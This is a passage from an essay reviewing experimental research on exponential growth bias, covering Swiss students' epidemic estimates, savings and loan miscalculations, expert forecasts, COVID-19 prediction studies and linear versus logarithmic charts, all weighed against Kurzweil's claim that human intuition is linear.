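However, the ranking depends on how one measures the fit. When the economists calculated the typical distance between a student's answers and each curve, the straight line did best and the exponential curve worst. The goods with the fastest growth probably dominate this measure. If the price of a 20-dollar good grows 50 per cent a year for twenty years, it reaches 220 dollars by simple interest, 1,170 by the quadratic curve and about 66,500 by compound interest. An answer of a few hundred dollars is therefore much closer to the straight line.

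At 3 per cent all the curves give similar prices, so we can learn little about how people reason from their estimates of slow growth. When growth is fast, their answers are so low and scattered that no curve describes them well. At 50 per cent, the exponential and linear curves each explained less than a tenth of the variation in the students' estimates.

### Thirty days of an epidemic

Schonger and Sele's experiment separates the possibilities better than any of these, because they described the same process in different words. They ran it online in Switzerland on 25 and 26 March 2020, when the country's schools and most shops were closed because of the coronavirus. They recruited university students in subjects such as law, medicine and architecture, and excluded those in mathematics, science and engineering. Every participant received ten francs regardless of performance and was asked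 to answer intuitively, without a calculator.

All the students read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Some learned that cases were growing by 26 per cent a day, others that they were doubling every three days, which is practically the same rate. They estimated the number of cases after thirty days, both at this rate and at a slower one, described as either 9 per cent a day or a doubling every eight days. They also estimated how many infections the country would avoid in thirty days if handwashing and social distancing slowed growth from the faster rate to the slower one.

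In the 2021 article, Schonger and Sele analyse only the 227 students who estimated numbers of cases. The full experiment had 459 participants. The other half estimated how long it would take to reach a million cases at each speed, and how much time the country would gain by slowing the disease. Schonger and Sele (2020) report both halves in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*.

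In the following table, an answer counts as biased if it gives too few cases, too long a time to reach a million, or too small a benefit from slowing the disease.

| Question | Correct answer | Median, growth as a percentage | Biased | Median, growth as a doubling time | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% | 15,000 | 41% |
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% | 256,000 | 67% |
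| Cases avoided by slowing growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 94% | 82,000 | 87% |
| Days to 1 million, slow growth | about 80 | 90 | 54% | 80 | 28% |
| Days to 1 million, fast growth | about 30 | 30 | 42% | 30 | 21% |
| Days gained by slowing growth | about 50 | 60 | 44% | 50 | 36% |

Students told that cases grew by 26 per cent a day gave a median estimate of 15,000 cases after thirty days, when the correct answer was a million. At that rate, the disease reaches 15,000 cases after about twelve days, eighteen days too early. Students told that cases doubled every three days came much closer, with a median of 256,000. Rounding the initial 974 cases up to 1,000 and doubling eight times instead of ten gives the same figure.

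### Fitting the formulas to the medians

We can calculate the value of β or α that each formula needs to reproduce the medians of the students who heard a percentage. If β or α described a fixed feature of human intuition, its value should be similar at both speeds.

| | 9 per cent a day | 26 per cent a day |
|---|---|---|
| Correct number of cases | 12,923 | 999,253 |
| Median answer | 5,000 | 15,000 |
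| Straight line (simple interest) | 3,604 | 8,571 |
| Quadratic | 7,036 | 37,213 |
| β, shrunken exponent with no multiplier | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| α, weighted average | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| α, Levy and Tasoff's own formula | 0.51 | 0.31 |

None of the fitted values is stable from one disease to the other. A shrunken exponent fitted to the slow disease would predict about 78,000 cases for the fast one, five times the median answer. Levy and Tasoff's formula would predict about 43,000, and the weighted average about 157,000. These formulas would therefore be poor guides to how a typical person judges growth at untested speeds. Different students might have made different mistakes, though, and the median needn't represent any one of them.

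The straight line predicts the answers better than one might expect. It needs no fitting, and the medians are 1.4 and 1.75 times its predictions. If Schonger and Sele had asked only for numbers of cases and given only percentages, one could fairly say that the typical student's intuition was not far from linear.

The answers from students who heard doubling times rule out linear intuition as a general description. A linear thinker who hears that 974 cases double every three days would add another 974 every three days and arrive at 10,714 after thirty. The students' median answer was 24 times as high. Levy and Tasoff's formula allows for some improvement, because they treat the length of a period as part of how the question is worded, and longer periods leave fewer chances to forget about compounding. With the α of 0.31 from the percentage question, the formula predicts that the median would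 rise from 15,000 to about 21,000, but it rose to 256,000.

Linear growth fits the answers to the questions about time even less well. If the disease added 26 per cent of the initial 974 cases each day, it would take almost eleven years to reach a million cases, and at 9 per cent it would take 31 years. The median answers were thirty days and ninety days. A shrunken exponent doesn't explain them either, because with the β of 0.39 from the question about cases, the answer for the faster disease should have been 76 days.

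So the students didn't simply read their answers from a flat curve they had in mind, because one curve can't give both 15,000 cases and a million on day thirty. This conclusion rests on comparing groups, since no student answered both kinds of question, but the students were assigned at random and the gap is huge.

The good answers about time may have less flattering explanations. People who have little idea may choose thirty, sixty or ninety days because these are one, two and three months. The question also mentions a million cases, so students could infer that the disease can get that far. And mistakes look smaller when measured in days, since guessing half the true number of cases is the same as being three days out. But someone who assumed linear growth would have been out by years, and the typical student correctly gave a longer time for the slower disease.

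### Intuition or mental arithmetic

Doubling times may help simply because they make the calculation easier. Hardly anyone can raise 1.26 to the thirtieth power in their head, but doubling about a thousand ten times is manageable. A student may multiply 26 per cent by thirty because it is the only calculation they can do, without believing that diseases spread linearly.

Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, distinguish arithmetic problems, which a pocket calculator can solve, from conceptual problems, which it can't. Both kinds seem to exist. Levy and Tasoff's participants could use any tool they liked, and about a third still ignored compounding. Foltice (2025), in *Exponential Growth Bias in an Inflationary World*, tested 354 American adults on savings and future prices. They significantly underestimated both, with and without calculators, and the underestimation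 was worse for prices.

A forecaster who publishes a date for some technology usually has a computer and plenty of time, so they should be able to avoid the arithmetic part of the error. Only the conceptual part can support Kurzweil's accusation.

### Slowing the growth, and what people think of each other

Students made their largest error on the question about slowing the disease. Those who heard percentages thought that the measures would prevent about 8,600 infections, when they would prevent 986,000. The correct answer is the number of cases under fast growth minus the number under slow growth, but most students didn't answer as if they had subtracted. Among those who heard percentages, 23 per cent gave exactly the difference between their own two estimates, and three-quarters of the rest gave a smaller number.

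The order of the questions made a big difference. When the question about slowing came first, the answers of students who heard percentages averaged about 37 per cent of the difference between the two outcomes they later estimated. For students who heard doubling times, the average was 14 per cent. When students estimated the two outcomes separately first, the figures rose to 69 and 81 per cent. These averages leave out some inconsistent or extreme answers. People evidently find it hard to see how much a change in the growth rate matters unless they work out each outcome first.

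This applies to both sides in an argument about technology. After thirty days the fast disease has 77 times as many cases as the slow one. If two people disagree about whether some quantity doubles every three years or every eight, their forecasts for thirty years ahead will differ by the same factor. An optimist who has the wrong doubling time can be as far wrong as a sceptic who forgets about compounding, and could easily fail to notice.

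Schonger and Sele also asked the students how they thought the other participants had done on the fast-growth question. Of those who had estimated cases, 83 per cent in the percentage group and 91 per cent in the doubling-time group thought most others had answered too low. They were right, but most of them had also answered too low, despite knowing about the bias.

Among the students who had estimated times, 66 per cent thought that most others had given too long a time. This time they were wrong, since only 42 per cent of the percentage group and 21 per cent of the doubling-time group had done so, and the median answer was correct. Educated people in 2020 had evidently heard that others underestimate exponential growth, and they assumed this of their fellow students even on a question where most had not underestimated it. Kurzweil's confidence that almost everyone around him thinks linearly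 is somewhat suspect for the same reason.

### Graphs and a taste for straight lines

The best recent evidence on graphs suggests that people imagine exponential growth as a curve that is too flat, rather than as a straight line. Ciccione and colleagues could explain their participants' answers by assuming that people usually recognize an exponential trend but occasionally mistake a noisy one for a quadratic. Participants underestimated the growth less when they knew more mathematics, when the graph had a logarithmic scale, and when it showed a clean curve instead of scattered points. The benefit of a clean curve suggests that the underestimation isn't simply an inability to picture exponential growth.

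People seem to have some preference for straight lines when they guess how two quantities are related. In 2007, the psychologists Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested this with chains of participants. Each participant learned a relationship between two quantities from examples, then made predictions that became the examples for the next participant. The chains tended to end with a straight line, usually a rising one, whatever relationship they started with.

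This suggests that people assume a straight line by default, and rely on that assumption more as information is lost. It doesn't show that they assume a straight line even when the evidence clearly curves. The experiment also didn't test trends over time, so it supports Kurzweil only indirectly. His claim would fit best where people know little about a technology's history and have only a vague sense that it is improving.

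### What the first premise may claim

The first premise in the argument against the sceptics, that people underestimate exponential growth, is true with qualifications. People who judge without calculating usually underestimate how large a quantity will become if they know its growth as a percentage or as a list of figures, and the error gets much worse when growth is fast. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that "human intuition is linear" as a general law. That claim describes perhaps a third of Americans on questions about interest, and it comes fairly close to the typical Swiss student's estimates when the growth of a disease is given as a daily percentage. It fails when students are given the disease's doubling time instead or have to name a date. Schonger and Sele count the idea that all growth is either linear or exponential among the popular misconceptions, and they note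 that people often use "linear thinker" as an insult.

Technology forecasts tend to use the wording that people misunderstand least. Kurzweil, for example, usually states how long computing power takes to double, and he argues about dates. A reader given only a percentage can convert it with the rule of 72, which Schonger and Sele recommend. Dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time, so something growing 9 per cent a day doubles in about eight days.

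Giving people a doubling time doesn't remove the error entirely. Two-thirds of the students who heard that cases doubled every three days still gave too low a number, and the median student in effect missed two doublings out of ten. A sceptic who made the same proportional mistake about computing power that doubles every year would expect a thousandfold increase to take about twelve and a half years instead of ten. A linear thinker, who adds the original amount once a year, would expect it to take 999. If a sceptic has heard Kurzweil's doubling time and still puts a date fifty years later than he does, a mistake of the size found in Switzerland is far too small to explain the difference. The sceptic more likely doubts that the doubling will continue or that it will lead to the predicted result.

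## Savings, debt and whether experts share the bias

Someone who gives a low forecast for a technology may doubt that its growth will last. With a savings account or a loan at a fixed rate of compound interest, the contract sets how the balance grows, so a person who knows the rate and still expects too small a balance has made a mistake. People also have money at stake and time to check the arithmetic, which makes savings and debts a fairer test of the bias than a list of numbers shown for twenty seconds.

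### Forty years of saving

McKenzie and Liersch (2011), in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, asked 99 students in San Diego how much money they would have if they saved 200 or 400 dollars a month at 5 or 10 per cent annual interest for 10, 20, 30 or 40 years. Some students had to guess, while others had to work out their answers with a basic calculator.

The table shows the balance for 400 dollars a month at 10 per cent, counting each year's 4,800 dollars as deposited at the start of the year.

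| Method | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 per cent once to all the deposits | 52,800 | 105,600 | 158,400 | 211,200 |
| Simple interest | 74,400 | 196,800 | 367,200 | 585,600 |
| Compound interest | 84,150 | 302,412 | 868,528 | 2,336,889 |

At least 60 per cent of the students with calculators gave exactly the figures in the first row, so their typical answer for forty years was 9 per cent of the correct one. The students who guessed did about as badly, with a median of 223,000 dollars. On average across all the questions, 90 per cent of students gave answers that were too low.

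These answers rise in a straight line, but simple interest can't explain them. With regular deposits, even simple interest produces a steepening curve, because the first deposit earns interest for forty years and the last for only one. The students ignored this effect as well as compounding. McKenzie and Liersch suspect that the regular deposits complicated the problem so much that people used a cruder rule. If so, the straight line may come from simplifying a hard calculation, and be only weak evidence of how people picture growth.

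The same mistake makes it look easy to catch up after a late start. In a second experiment, Alan saves 100 dollars a month for forty years at 10 per cent, while Bill waits twenty years before he begins. Bill would have to save 773 dollars a month to end up with as much as Alan, but about half the students said 200. At 5 per cent the right answer is 365 dollars, and the most common answer was again 200. The 37 students out of 100 who could correctly explain compound interest gave practically the same answers as everyone else.

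### How many people ignore compounding

Levy and Tasoff's test of a representative American panel gives a better idea of how much people differ. The table groups people by α, which is 0 for someone who assumes simple interest and 1 for someone who compounds correctly.

| What a person's answers implied | α | Share of 561 people |
|---|---|---|
| No compounding | 0 | 33% |
| Some compounding, but too little | between 0 and 1 | about 48% |
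| Accurate compounding | 0.99 to 1.01 | 4% |
| Too much compounding if above 1, no clear meaning if below 0 | above 1 or below 0 | about 15% |

Levy and Tasoff write in their introduction that 96 per cent of people were below 1, which would mean that almost nobody overestimated compound growth. This is hard to reconcile with their detailed results, because at least 11 per cent would then have to be below 0. With a third at exactly 0, the remaining 56 per cent would need an average above 1 to produce the reported mean of 0.60, but nearly all of them are supposed to be below 1. The 96 per cent is more probably the share of people who weren't accurate, including a fair number who overestimated.

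Some of the people who appeared to think linearly may also have done so only on that occasion. Levy and Tasoff gave everyone a second set of questions. Of the 126 people in the control group whose first answers implied an α of 0, only 78 gave second answers that implied the same.

People who ignore compounding underestimate steady growth, but they can badly overestimate the typical result when growth is interrupted by severe losses. *Hidden Skewness* describes an asset worth 10,000 that has an equal chance of gaining 70 per cent or losing 60 per cent in each of twelve periods. Someone who adds the percentages sees an average gain of 5 per cent per period and expects about 16,000. But a gain followed by a loss leaves only 1.7 × 0.4 = 68 per cent of the money, so after six of each the asset is worth 989. In the study, 43 per cent of participants bet on a result between 12,800 and 19,200. Only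 6 per cent chose the lowest range, although the price ends up there four times out of five.

### Household debt and wealth

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, linked the bias to what households save and owe. They used American surveys from 1977 and 1983 that asked people how much they would expect to repay in total for a 1,000-dollar purchase in twelve monthly instalments, and what interest rate this implied. Someone who expected to repay 1,200 dollars might say 20 per cent. The true rate is 35 per cent, because the borrower repays part of the loan each month and so owes, on average, little more than half of it over the year. According to McKenzie and Liersch, 98 per cent of people named too low a rate.

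Stango and Zinman found that households with larger errors borrowed more, saved less and preferred shorter maturities, even after controlling for many other household characteristics. These households also used financial advice more and benefited more from it.

But McKenzie and Liersch doubt that the survey question measures exponential growth bias, since people can understand compounding and still forget that the loan shrinks as they repay it. *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, another paper by Stango and Zinman, reports that when a series of payments implies a rate of 50 per cent, the typical consumer names a rate about thirty points too low. On a one-year loan of 1,000 dollars at 50 per cent, the borrower repays about 1,291 dollars. Someone who forgot only that the loan shrinks would treat the 291 dollars of interest as a rate of 29 per cent, which is 21 points too low. This oversight alone could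 account for about two-thirds of the typical error.

Levy and Tasoff's measure avoids this problem because it uses ten paid questions about growth instead of the old survey question. Among the 296 participants whose financial records they had, people who compounded correctly had 55 to 90 per cent more assets than those who ignored compounding, after adjusting for income, age, education and a few other factors. *The Role of Time Preferences and Exponential-Growth Bias in Retirement Savings* (2015) also finds that the bias predicts retirement savings, even with controls for IQ, financial literacy and the tendency to put off sacrifices.

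### Whether the bias causes people to save less

The correlations can't establish that the bias causes people to save too little and borrow too much, although the subtitle of Teichman and Zamir's article offers it as a reason. People with savings can watch interest compound on their statements, so wealth may instead reduce the bias. Levy and Tasoff acknowledge that the influence could run in this direction. Han and Yin (2023) note in *Interest Rate Misperception in the Credit Card Market* that few studies have examined whether beliefs about the cost of debt cause people to borrow.

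People who underestimate growth may save too much or too little. McKenzie and Liersch's students typically thought they would need 500,000 dollars to retire in forty years. At 10 per cent interest, 86 dollars a month is enough, but a student who adds the 10 per cent only once would think it takes 947 dollars a month. Nearly all the students named a higher monthly deposit than their own target required, so they would have saved too much if they had been determined to reach it. But a student who is unsure whether saving is worthwhile may save too little, because the reward looks small. In Levy and Tasoff's theory, both reactions are possible, and people are sure to save too little only under certain assumptions about how willing they are to move spending from one year to another.

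Experiments can separate cause from correlation by showing a projected balance to some savers and not to others. McKenzie and Liersch did this with 250 employees of a large American company. Half saw their current retirement balance, and half saw an estimate of their balance at retirement. Afterwards, 41 per cent of those who saw the estimate were more interested in saving than before, compared with 27 per cent of the others. However, the average increase in interest didn't differ reliably between the groups. Only 9 per cent of invited employees had agreed to take part.

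Some employees may have wanted to save more because the estimate was disappointingly small. To rule this out, McKenzie and Liersch asked 80 students to guess what saving 200 dollars a month would come to after forty years at 10 per cent. The typical guess was about 106,000 dollars. Half of the students then learned that the answer was 1,168,000 dollars, and these students reported more motivation to increase their saving. However, the two groups gave the same amounts when asked how much they would like to deposit.

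These experiments measured what people said they wanted to do, not what they later contributed. Goda, Manchester and Sojourner (2014) tested how projections of retirement income affect saving. Levy and Tasoff list that experiment among attempts to correct the bias, which together had mixed results. In their own attempt, showing people a graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rate did not make their answers more accurate.

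Evidence that the bias harms people is somewhat better in the loan market. American law requires lenders to disclose interest rates, but the authorities enforced this more strictly for some lenders and in some years than in others. Stango and Zinman (2011), in *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation, and Market Outcomes*, used these differences to test whether lenders charge more to customers who misjudge rates. According to Levy and Tasoff's summary, the gap between the rates paid by the most and least biased borrowers was smaller where lenders had to disclose them. This suggests that misjudging a rate costs people money, though the measure of bias again came from the question about instalments.

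### Experts, education and calculators

Experts share the bias. *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) reports four experiments in which people estimated how much an economy would grow. Both laypeople and experts clearly underestimated the total whenever growth exceeded 1 per cent a year, but the experts underestimated it less. Rewards for accuracy made no difference.

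Econlib's *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?* quotes results from one task in which the correct answer was total growth of 238.64 per cent. About 90 per cent of participants gave a lower figure, and only 10 to 15 per cent gave an answer between half and double the correct one. The question was presumably how much an economy grows in 25 years at 5 per cent a year, since that gives the same figure. Adding 5 per cent 25 times gives 125 per cent, just over half the correct answer, so most participants must have expected even less growth than a linear thinker would.

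A writer on Econlib asks whether people would make the same mistake about the growth of algae. If so, the experiment is about innumeracy, not economics. Christandl and Fetchenhauer's results suggest that it is, because people did only slightly better when the question was about a financial investment.

General education seems to offer little protection against the bias. In Levy and Tasoff's sample, α was not correlated with education, age or success on an easy question about a single period of interest. Calculating a percentage is apparently a different skill from seeing how percentages compound. However, Levy and Tasoff cite earlier research by Almenberg and Gerdes in which people with more financial literacy, measured in a different way, were less biased.

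McKenzie and Liersch's students did no better with a basic calculator, but the 6 per cent of Levy and Tasoff's participants who reported using an online calculator had a median α of 0.96, compared with 0.56 for people who didn't use financial calculators. The online calculator users may have been better at such problems anyway, but the tools also differ. An online financial calculator applies the compound-interest formula itself, while a basic one only does the sums its user enters, and most of McKenzie and Liersch's students entered the wrong sum. After the experiment, every student in the calculator group thought the calculator had made their answers more accurate.

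### Whether people know they are biased

Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, found that people are too confident in their answers to questions about exponential growth, and in their ability to answer them with a spreadsheet. They think this explains why the market hasn't solved the problem of exponential growth bias, since people who don't expect to make mistakes won't pay someone to do the calculation for them.

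In an early version of their research from 2012, Levy and Tasoff paid people for accuracy and asked how much of their earnings they would give up to get the correct answer. Wrong answers cost participants $13.94 on average, but they offered only $5.76 for the correct one. If they weighed gains and losses equally, they expected to lose less than half of what they actually lost.

Cordes and colleagues also found, in an experiment that paid for accuracy, that participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy. The amount they would pay for help with arithmetic was almost unrelated to how much the help would improve their answers, so people don't seem to know which part of the problem they find difficult. The Swiss students who estimated coronavirus cases knew that others tended to answer too low, but knowing this about others evidently doesn't stop people from being overconfident about themselves.

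### Forecasters who calculate

These experiments make premise 2, that sceptics of fast technological change underestimate exponential growth, plausible for a sceptic who names a date off the top of their head. Experts, well-educated people and people who can explain compound interest can all make this mistake. The Nobel laureate on Kurzweil's panel may have made it when he guessed a hundred years.

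People with a poor intuition for growth can still get the right answer by calculating. One of Britain's payday lenders advertised loans at 1 per cent a day. At that rate, a debt of 100 pounds compounds to almost 3,800 in a year, though a borrower who adds up the percentages would expect 465. The lender's employees might guess just as badly, but their guesses don't affect what it charges, because it calculates the interest. Similarly, a technology forecaster with a poor intuition for growth can enter a growth rate in a spreadsheet and get the right multiple.

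A forecaster using a spreadsheet can still make the linear mistake by adding the same amount each year, much as the students multiplied by 1.1 only once, but this mistake is visible in the formula. If the formula compounds correctly and the forecast still predicts slow change, the cause is the forecaster's assumptions about the growth or its effects. It isn't exponential growth bias, even if the forecaster would fail every test of that bias without a computer.

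## What the COVID-19 studies found

In the spring of 2020, researchers could study exponential growth bias using coronavirus case counts, which almost everyone was following. Reported cases were doubling every few days in many countries, so researchers didn't have to invent a growing index and tell people to assume it would keep growing. Some could compare people's guesses with the real numbers, including numbers reported later.

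### Remembering a week of growth

Lammers and colleagues ran three studies in the second half of March 2020. They recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and allowed each person to take part only once. In the first study, participants guessed the total number of American cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March. On average, they guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7 per cent.

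People guessed too many cases at the start and too few at the end, so they must have imagined a curve that was too flat. If they had only thought the virus was rarer than it was, their guesses would have been too low on all five days.

Lammers and colleagues also make the stronger claim that people saw the growth in largely linear terms. Their evidence is that a straight line described the average guesses well, but five days is too short to tell a straight line from a curve. Suppose there are 100 cases on Tuesday and the number doubles every three days, growing by 26 per cent a day. The table compares this with the guesses of two imaginary people who both get the average for the week right. One thinks cases grow by 13 per cent a day, and the other thinks the same number is added each day.

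| | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 126 | 159 | 200 | 252 |
| Guess assuming 13 per cent a day | 129 | 146 | 165 | 186 | 211 |
| Guess assuming a straight line | 127 | 147 | 167 | 188 | 208 |

Both people guess too high for three days and too low for two, and both understate the rise by about 46 per cent, much like the real participants. Their guesses never differ by more than 2 per cent. Even the true numbers are nearly linear over such a short time, with the best-fitting line accounting for 98 per cent of their variation. The study is good evidence that people underestimated the growth, but it can't show that they thought it was linear.

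A forecaster may give a low number because they expect a lockdown to work, but these participants were judging growth that had already happened. However, they had to remember the news. Someone who remembered one figure from that week but not its day might produce a flat curve by giving similar numbers for all five days.

Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, and gave higher estimates than liberals for the first three days. Lammers and colleagues connect this with President Trump's remarks playing down the virus. The difference suggests that the error depended partly on what people had heard and believed about the epidemic, not only on a general inability to picture growth.

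### Predicting the next two weeks

In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) showed 334 people in 43 countries three weekly case counts from an unnamed country and asked them to predict the counts for weeks four and five. The counts were real data from Germany, the United States, France and Spain, but nobody saw figures from their own country. Participants earned a bonus if a prediction was within 5 per cent of the actual count.

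| | Week 4, actual | Week 4, median prediction | Week 5, actual | Week 5, median prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the outbreak | 1,540 | 521 | 9,189 | 1,081 |
| Later in the outbreak | 17,450 | 9,500 | 55,934 | 18,000 |

Between weeks four and five, the real number of cases grew sixfold early in the outbreak and about threefold later. The median prediction roughly doubled both times. The Leiden students in the 1970s had also responded little to how fast a series was growing. Some of the shortfall in the COVID-19 predictions may be excusable, because three numbers aren't enough to predict exactly how an epidemic will develop.

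On a logarithmic scale, the median participant missed 42 per cent of the growth up to week four and 46 per cent up to week five. These figures correspond to β values of 0.58 and 0.54 in the formula with a shrunken exponent, so the median participant expected a little over half the true growth rate.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested the shape of the predictions. The predictions were closer to a straight line than to the real numbers, but they curved upwards too much to fit one. The researchers conclude that people "do not seem to have a linear model in mind", but one that curves too little. This is better evidence about the shape of the error than the five days in Lammers's study, and it agrees with most of the research on savings and number series.

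Participants in countries with at least 1,000 cases made larger errors than those in countries with fewer than 100. This is surprising if people who experience fast growth learn to expect it, as Keren suggested after comparing Israelis and Canadians. Banerjee and colleagues speculate that people in the worse-hit countries had grown tired of the subject. Another possibility is that people learn less from a few weeks of an epidemic than from years of high inflation.

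### Recognizing a curve

People may understand exponential growth better than their numerical answers suggest. For *The Coronavirus Exponential* (2020), Podkul, Vittert and colleagues surveyed 2,312 Americans between 27 March and 3 April 2020. Half read that ten people a day catch a disease, and 73 per cent of them correctly answered that 100 people would have caught it after ten days. The other half read that each infected person also infects ten more the next day. The expected answer was ten billion, and nine out of ten of them gave a lower number.

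That result exaggerates how badly people did. Ten billion is more than the world's population, so anyone who assumed the disease would infect everyone on Earth also gave too low a number.

The respondents then saw a chart with a straight line, a gentle exponential curve and a steep one. Half of them imagined someone texting a joke to two friends, who each text it to two more the next day, and so on for a week. Of this half, 57 per cent correctly chose the steep curve to show how many people would receive the joke. Another 32 per cent chose the gentle curve, according to the table and description of the chart by Podkul and colleagues, although they write that these people chose a linear trend. The remaining 11 per cent chose the straight line. Underestimating the speed of exponential growth was therefore nearly three times as common as mistaking it for linear growth.

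Some people will have guessed right by luck, since there were only three lines to choose from, and respondents also seem to have favoured curves in general. The other half of the sample imagined someone texting two new friends each day, which gives a straight line, and 54 per cent of them chose one of the curves. Podkul and colleagues suggest this was because the news had been full of exponential charts. Still, only 26 per cent chose the steep curve in this version, which means many people could tell the two situations apart even if they couldn't calculate the result.

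### Attempts to correct the error

In the second study by Lammers and colleagues, half the participants read a short warning that many people wrongly imagine a steady pace and that the number of patients "doubles and keeps doubling every three days", before they guessed the past week's cases. These participants' guesses curved upwards more than the others', but still not enough.

In the third study, participants forecast the number of cases fifteen days ahead, knowing the current number and that it was doubling every three days. Half gave their forecast immediately, while the others first estimated the number at four earlier points, three days apart. The second group's final forecasts were 173 per cent higher, a difference of about one and a half of the five doublings that would take place in fifteen days.

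Lammers and colleagues note that earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed, and they suggest that people were more receptive this time because the virus threatened them personally. A simpler explanation may be that the arithmetic was easier. Each step in the third coronavirus study was one doubling, so people only had to multiply by two, as Schonger and Sele's students could when given a doubling time. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants, who gained nothing from working year by year, had to infer the growth rate from a list of numbers.

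In a discussion paper for the economics institute IZA, Banerjee and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation*, compared four corrections in a randomized experiment:

- **Step:** participants predicted case numbers in several short steps.
- **Feedback-N:** they learned in numbers how far off their predictions had been.
- **Feedback-G:** they saw their errors on a graph.
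- **Forecast:** they received a range for the future number of cases from a statistical model.

All four corrections reduced the bias. Predicting in steps had the smallest effect, but it was the only correction that left people to find the answer by themselves. The forecast range shows roughly where the answer lies, and someone who learns that their last prediction was much too low can do better next time just by naming a larger number. The larger effects of the other three corrections therefore don't necessarily mean that they taught people more about growth.

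### Logarithmic charts

Newspapers often plotted the pandemic on a logarithmic scale, and researchers disagreed about whether this helped readers. Romano, Sotis and colleagues described an experiment with 2,000 Americans in an article for the London School of Economics' COVID-19 blog. Half saw American deaths plotted on a linear axis, and half saw the same deaths on a logarithmic axis. When asked in which of two weeks more people had died, 84 per cent of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41 per cent of the logarithmic group. Both groups were about equally confident.

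The logarithmic group was also worse at predicting the number of deaths a week later. It predicted 71,250 on average and the linear group predicted 63,429, but the actual number was 54,256. Romano and colleagues concluded that the media should always show a linear chart, either alone or beside a logarithmic one.

The psychologists Florian Hutzler and Stefan Hawelka and their team reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In an experiment described in the University of Salzburg's *COVID-19. How to clearly communicate the significance of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people saw charts of the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and estimated the number of infections on day 30. They greatly underestimated it with linear charts but predicted it reliably with logarithmic charts, where they only had to continue a straight line.

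Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suspected that earlier researchers had disagreed because they set different tasks. They showed made-up case numbers for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic to students in Vilnius, and analysed the answers of 95 students. Everyone answered the same questions, but some students saw a linear axis and others a logarithmic one.

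| Question | Correct, linear axis | Correct, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| Did Spain's daily cases rise more between days 4 and 5 or days 6 and 7? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow more like Spain's or Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

The linear axis was better for reading numbers off the chart, and the logarithmic axis was better for seeing which country the Czech Republic would resemble. Many of the mistakes came from reading a logarithmic axis as if it were linear. For example, the point for Spain on day 6 was halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, or about 316 on a logarithmic axis, but many students answered 500.

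A fifth question asked how many new cases the Czech Republic would have on day 10. The correct answer was 640. With the linear axis, students of foreign languages gave 282 on average and computer science students gave 414. With the logarithmic axis, both groups overestimated.

This helps explain how Romano and Hutzler could both be right. A logarithmic chart seems to make people predict larger numbers, and whether this improves their predictions depends on what happens next. Hutzler's imaginary epidemic kept growing exponentially for ten more days, so higher predictions were more accurate. In Romano's study, American deaths rose much less over the following week than either group expected, and the logarithmic chart made the overestimate larger.

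The design of the charts may also have affected the results. A reader pointed out in a comment under Romano's article that the logarithmic axis had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000, the range where people had to read it. Romano and colleagues replied that they had taken the design from a popular website and accepted that other questions or a different logarithmic chart might have given better results.

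Kurzweil recommends logarithmic charts as a remedy for linear thinking. The experiments support him when growth continues at the same rate, but the charts can lead people to overestimate future growth when it slows.

Another reader of Romano's article remarked that humans are linear thinkers by nature. Romano and colleagues doubted this, citing research in which children and non-Western adults intuitively spaced numbers logarithmically. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also link spacing numbers evenly to formal Western education. Arranging numbers on a line is a different task from predicting a trend, but if the two are related, schooling may partly explain the preference for straight lines.

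Teaching can improve how people read these charts. After two slides of explanation, the Vilnius computer science students who saw linear charts raised their average answer to the fifth question from 414 to 615, and the language students raised theirs from 282 to 406. But everyone received the explanation and answered the same questions twice, so a second look at the chart may have caused some of the improvement.

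### Whether the bias changed behaviour

In their second and third studies, Lammers and colleagues also asked participants about social distancing. In both studies, those who had received the warning or worked in steps supported it more than the others did. If the help had no effect, differences this large would arise by chance in only about two in a hundred experiments. Because the researchers assigned participants at random, this is fairly good evidence that the help increased stated support.

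The reason the warning worked is less clear, because only the people who received it were told that cases were doubling every three days. It gave them alarming news as well as correcting their reasoning. The third study is more convincing because everyone in it knew the doubling time. A statistical analysis suggested that working in steps increased support by raising people's estimates, although the steps may also have made them think longer about the epidemic getting worse.

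In Banerjee and Majumdar's experiment, the corrections also made people invest less in a risky asset and feel less optimistic about the economy. This experiment was randomized too, so it supports the idea that people's forecasts of the virus influenced their other decisions, at least during the study.

The evidence on daily behaviour is mostly correlational. Banerjee and colleagues found that people who underestimated the growth more also reported less compliance with safety measures. They were less likely to stay at home, minimize contact and avoid gatherings, but more likely to wear masks. The researchers suggest that people who went out more needed masks more. They also say that their study was not designed to show whether the bias caused the behaviour. A lack of interest in the virus, for example, might have led people both to predict too few cases and to go out more.

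Other studies found no such connection. In the survey by Podkul and colleagues, people who chose the right curve were no more worried about catching COVID-19 than people who chose a wrong one. Banerjee and colleagues cite research by Pennycook and others in which people with better reasoning skills had fewer misconceptions about the virus but did not consistently see it as riskier or intend to change their behaviour more.

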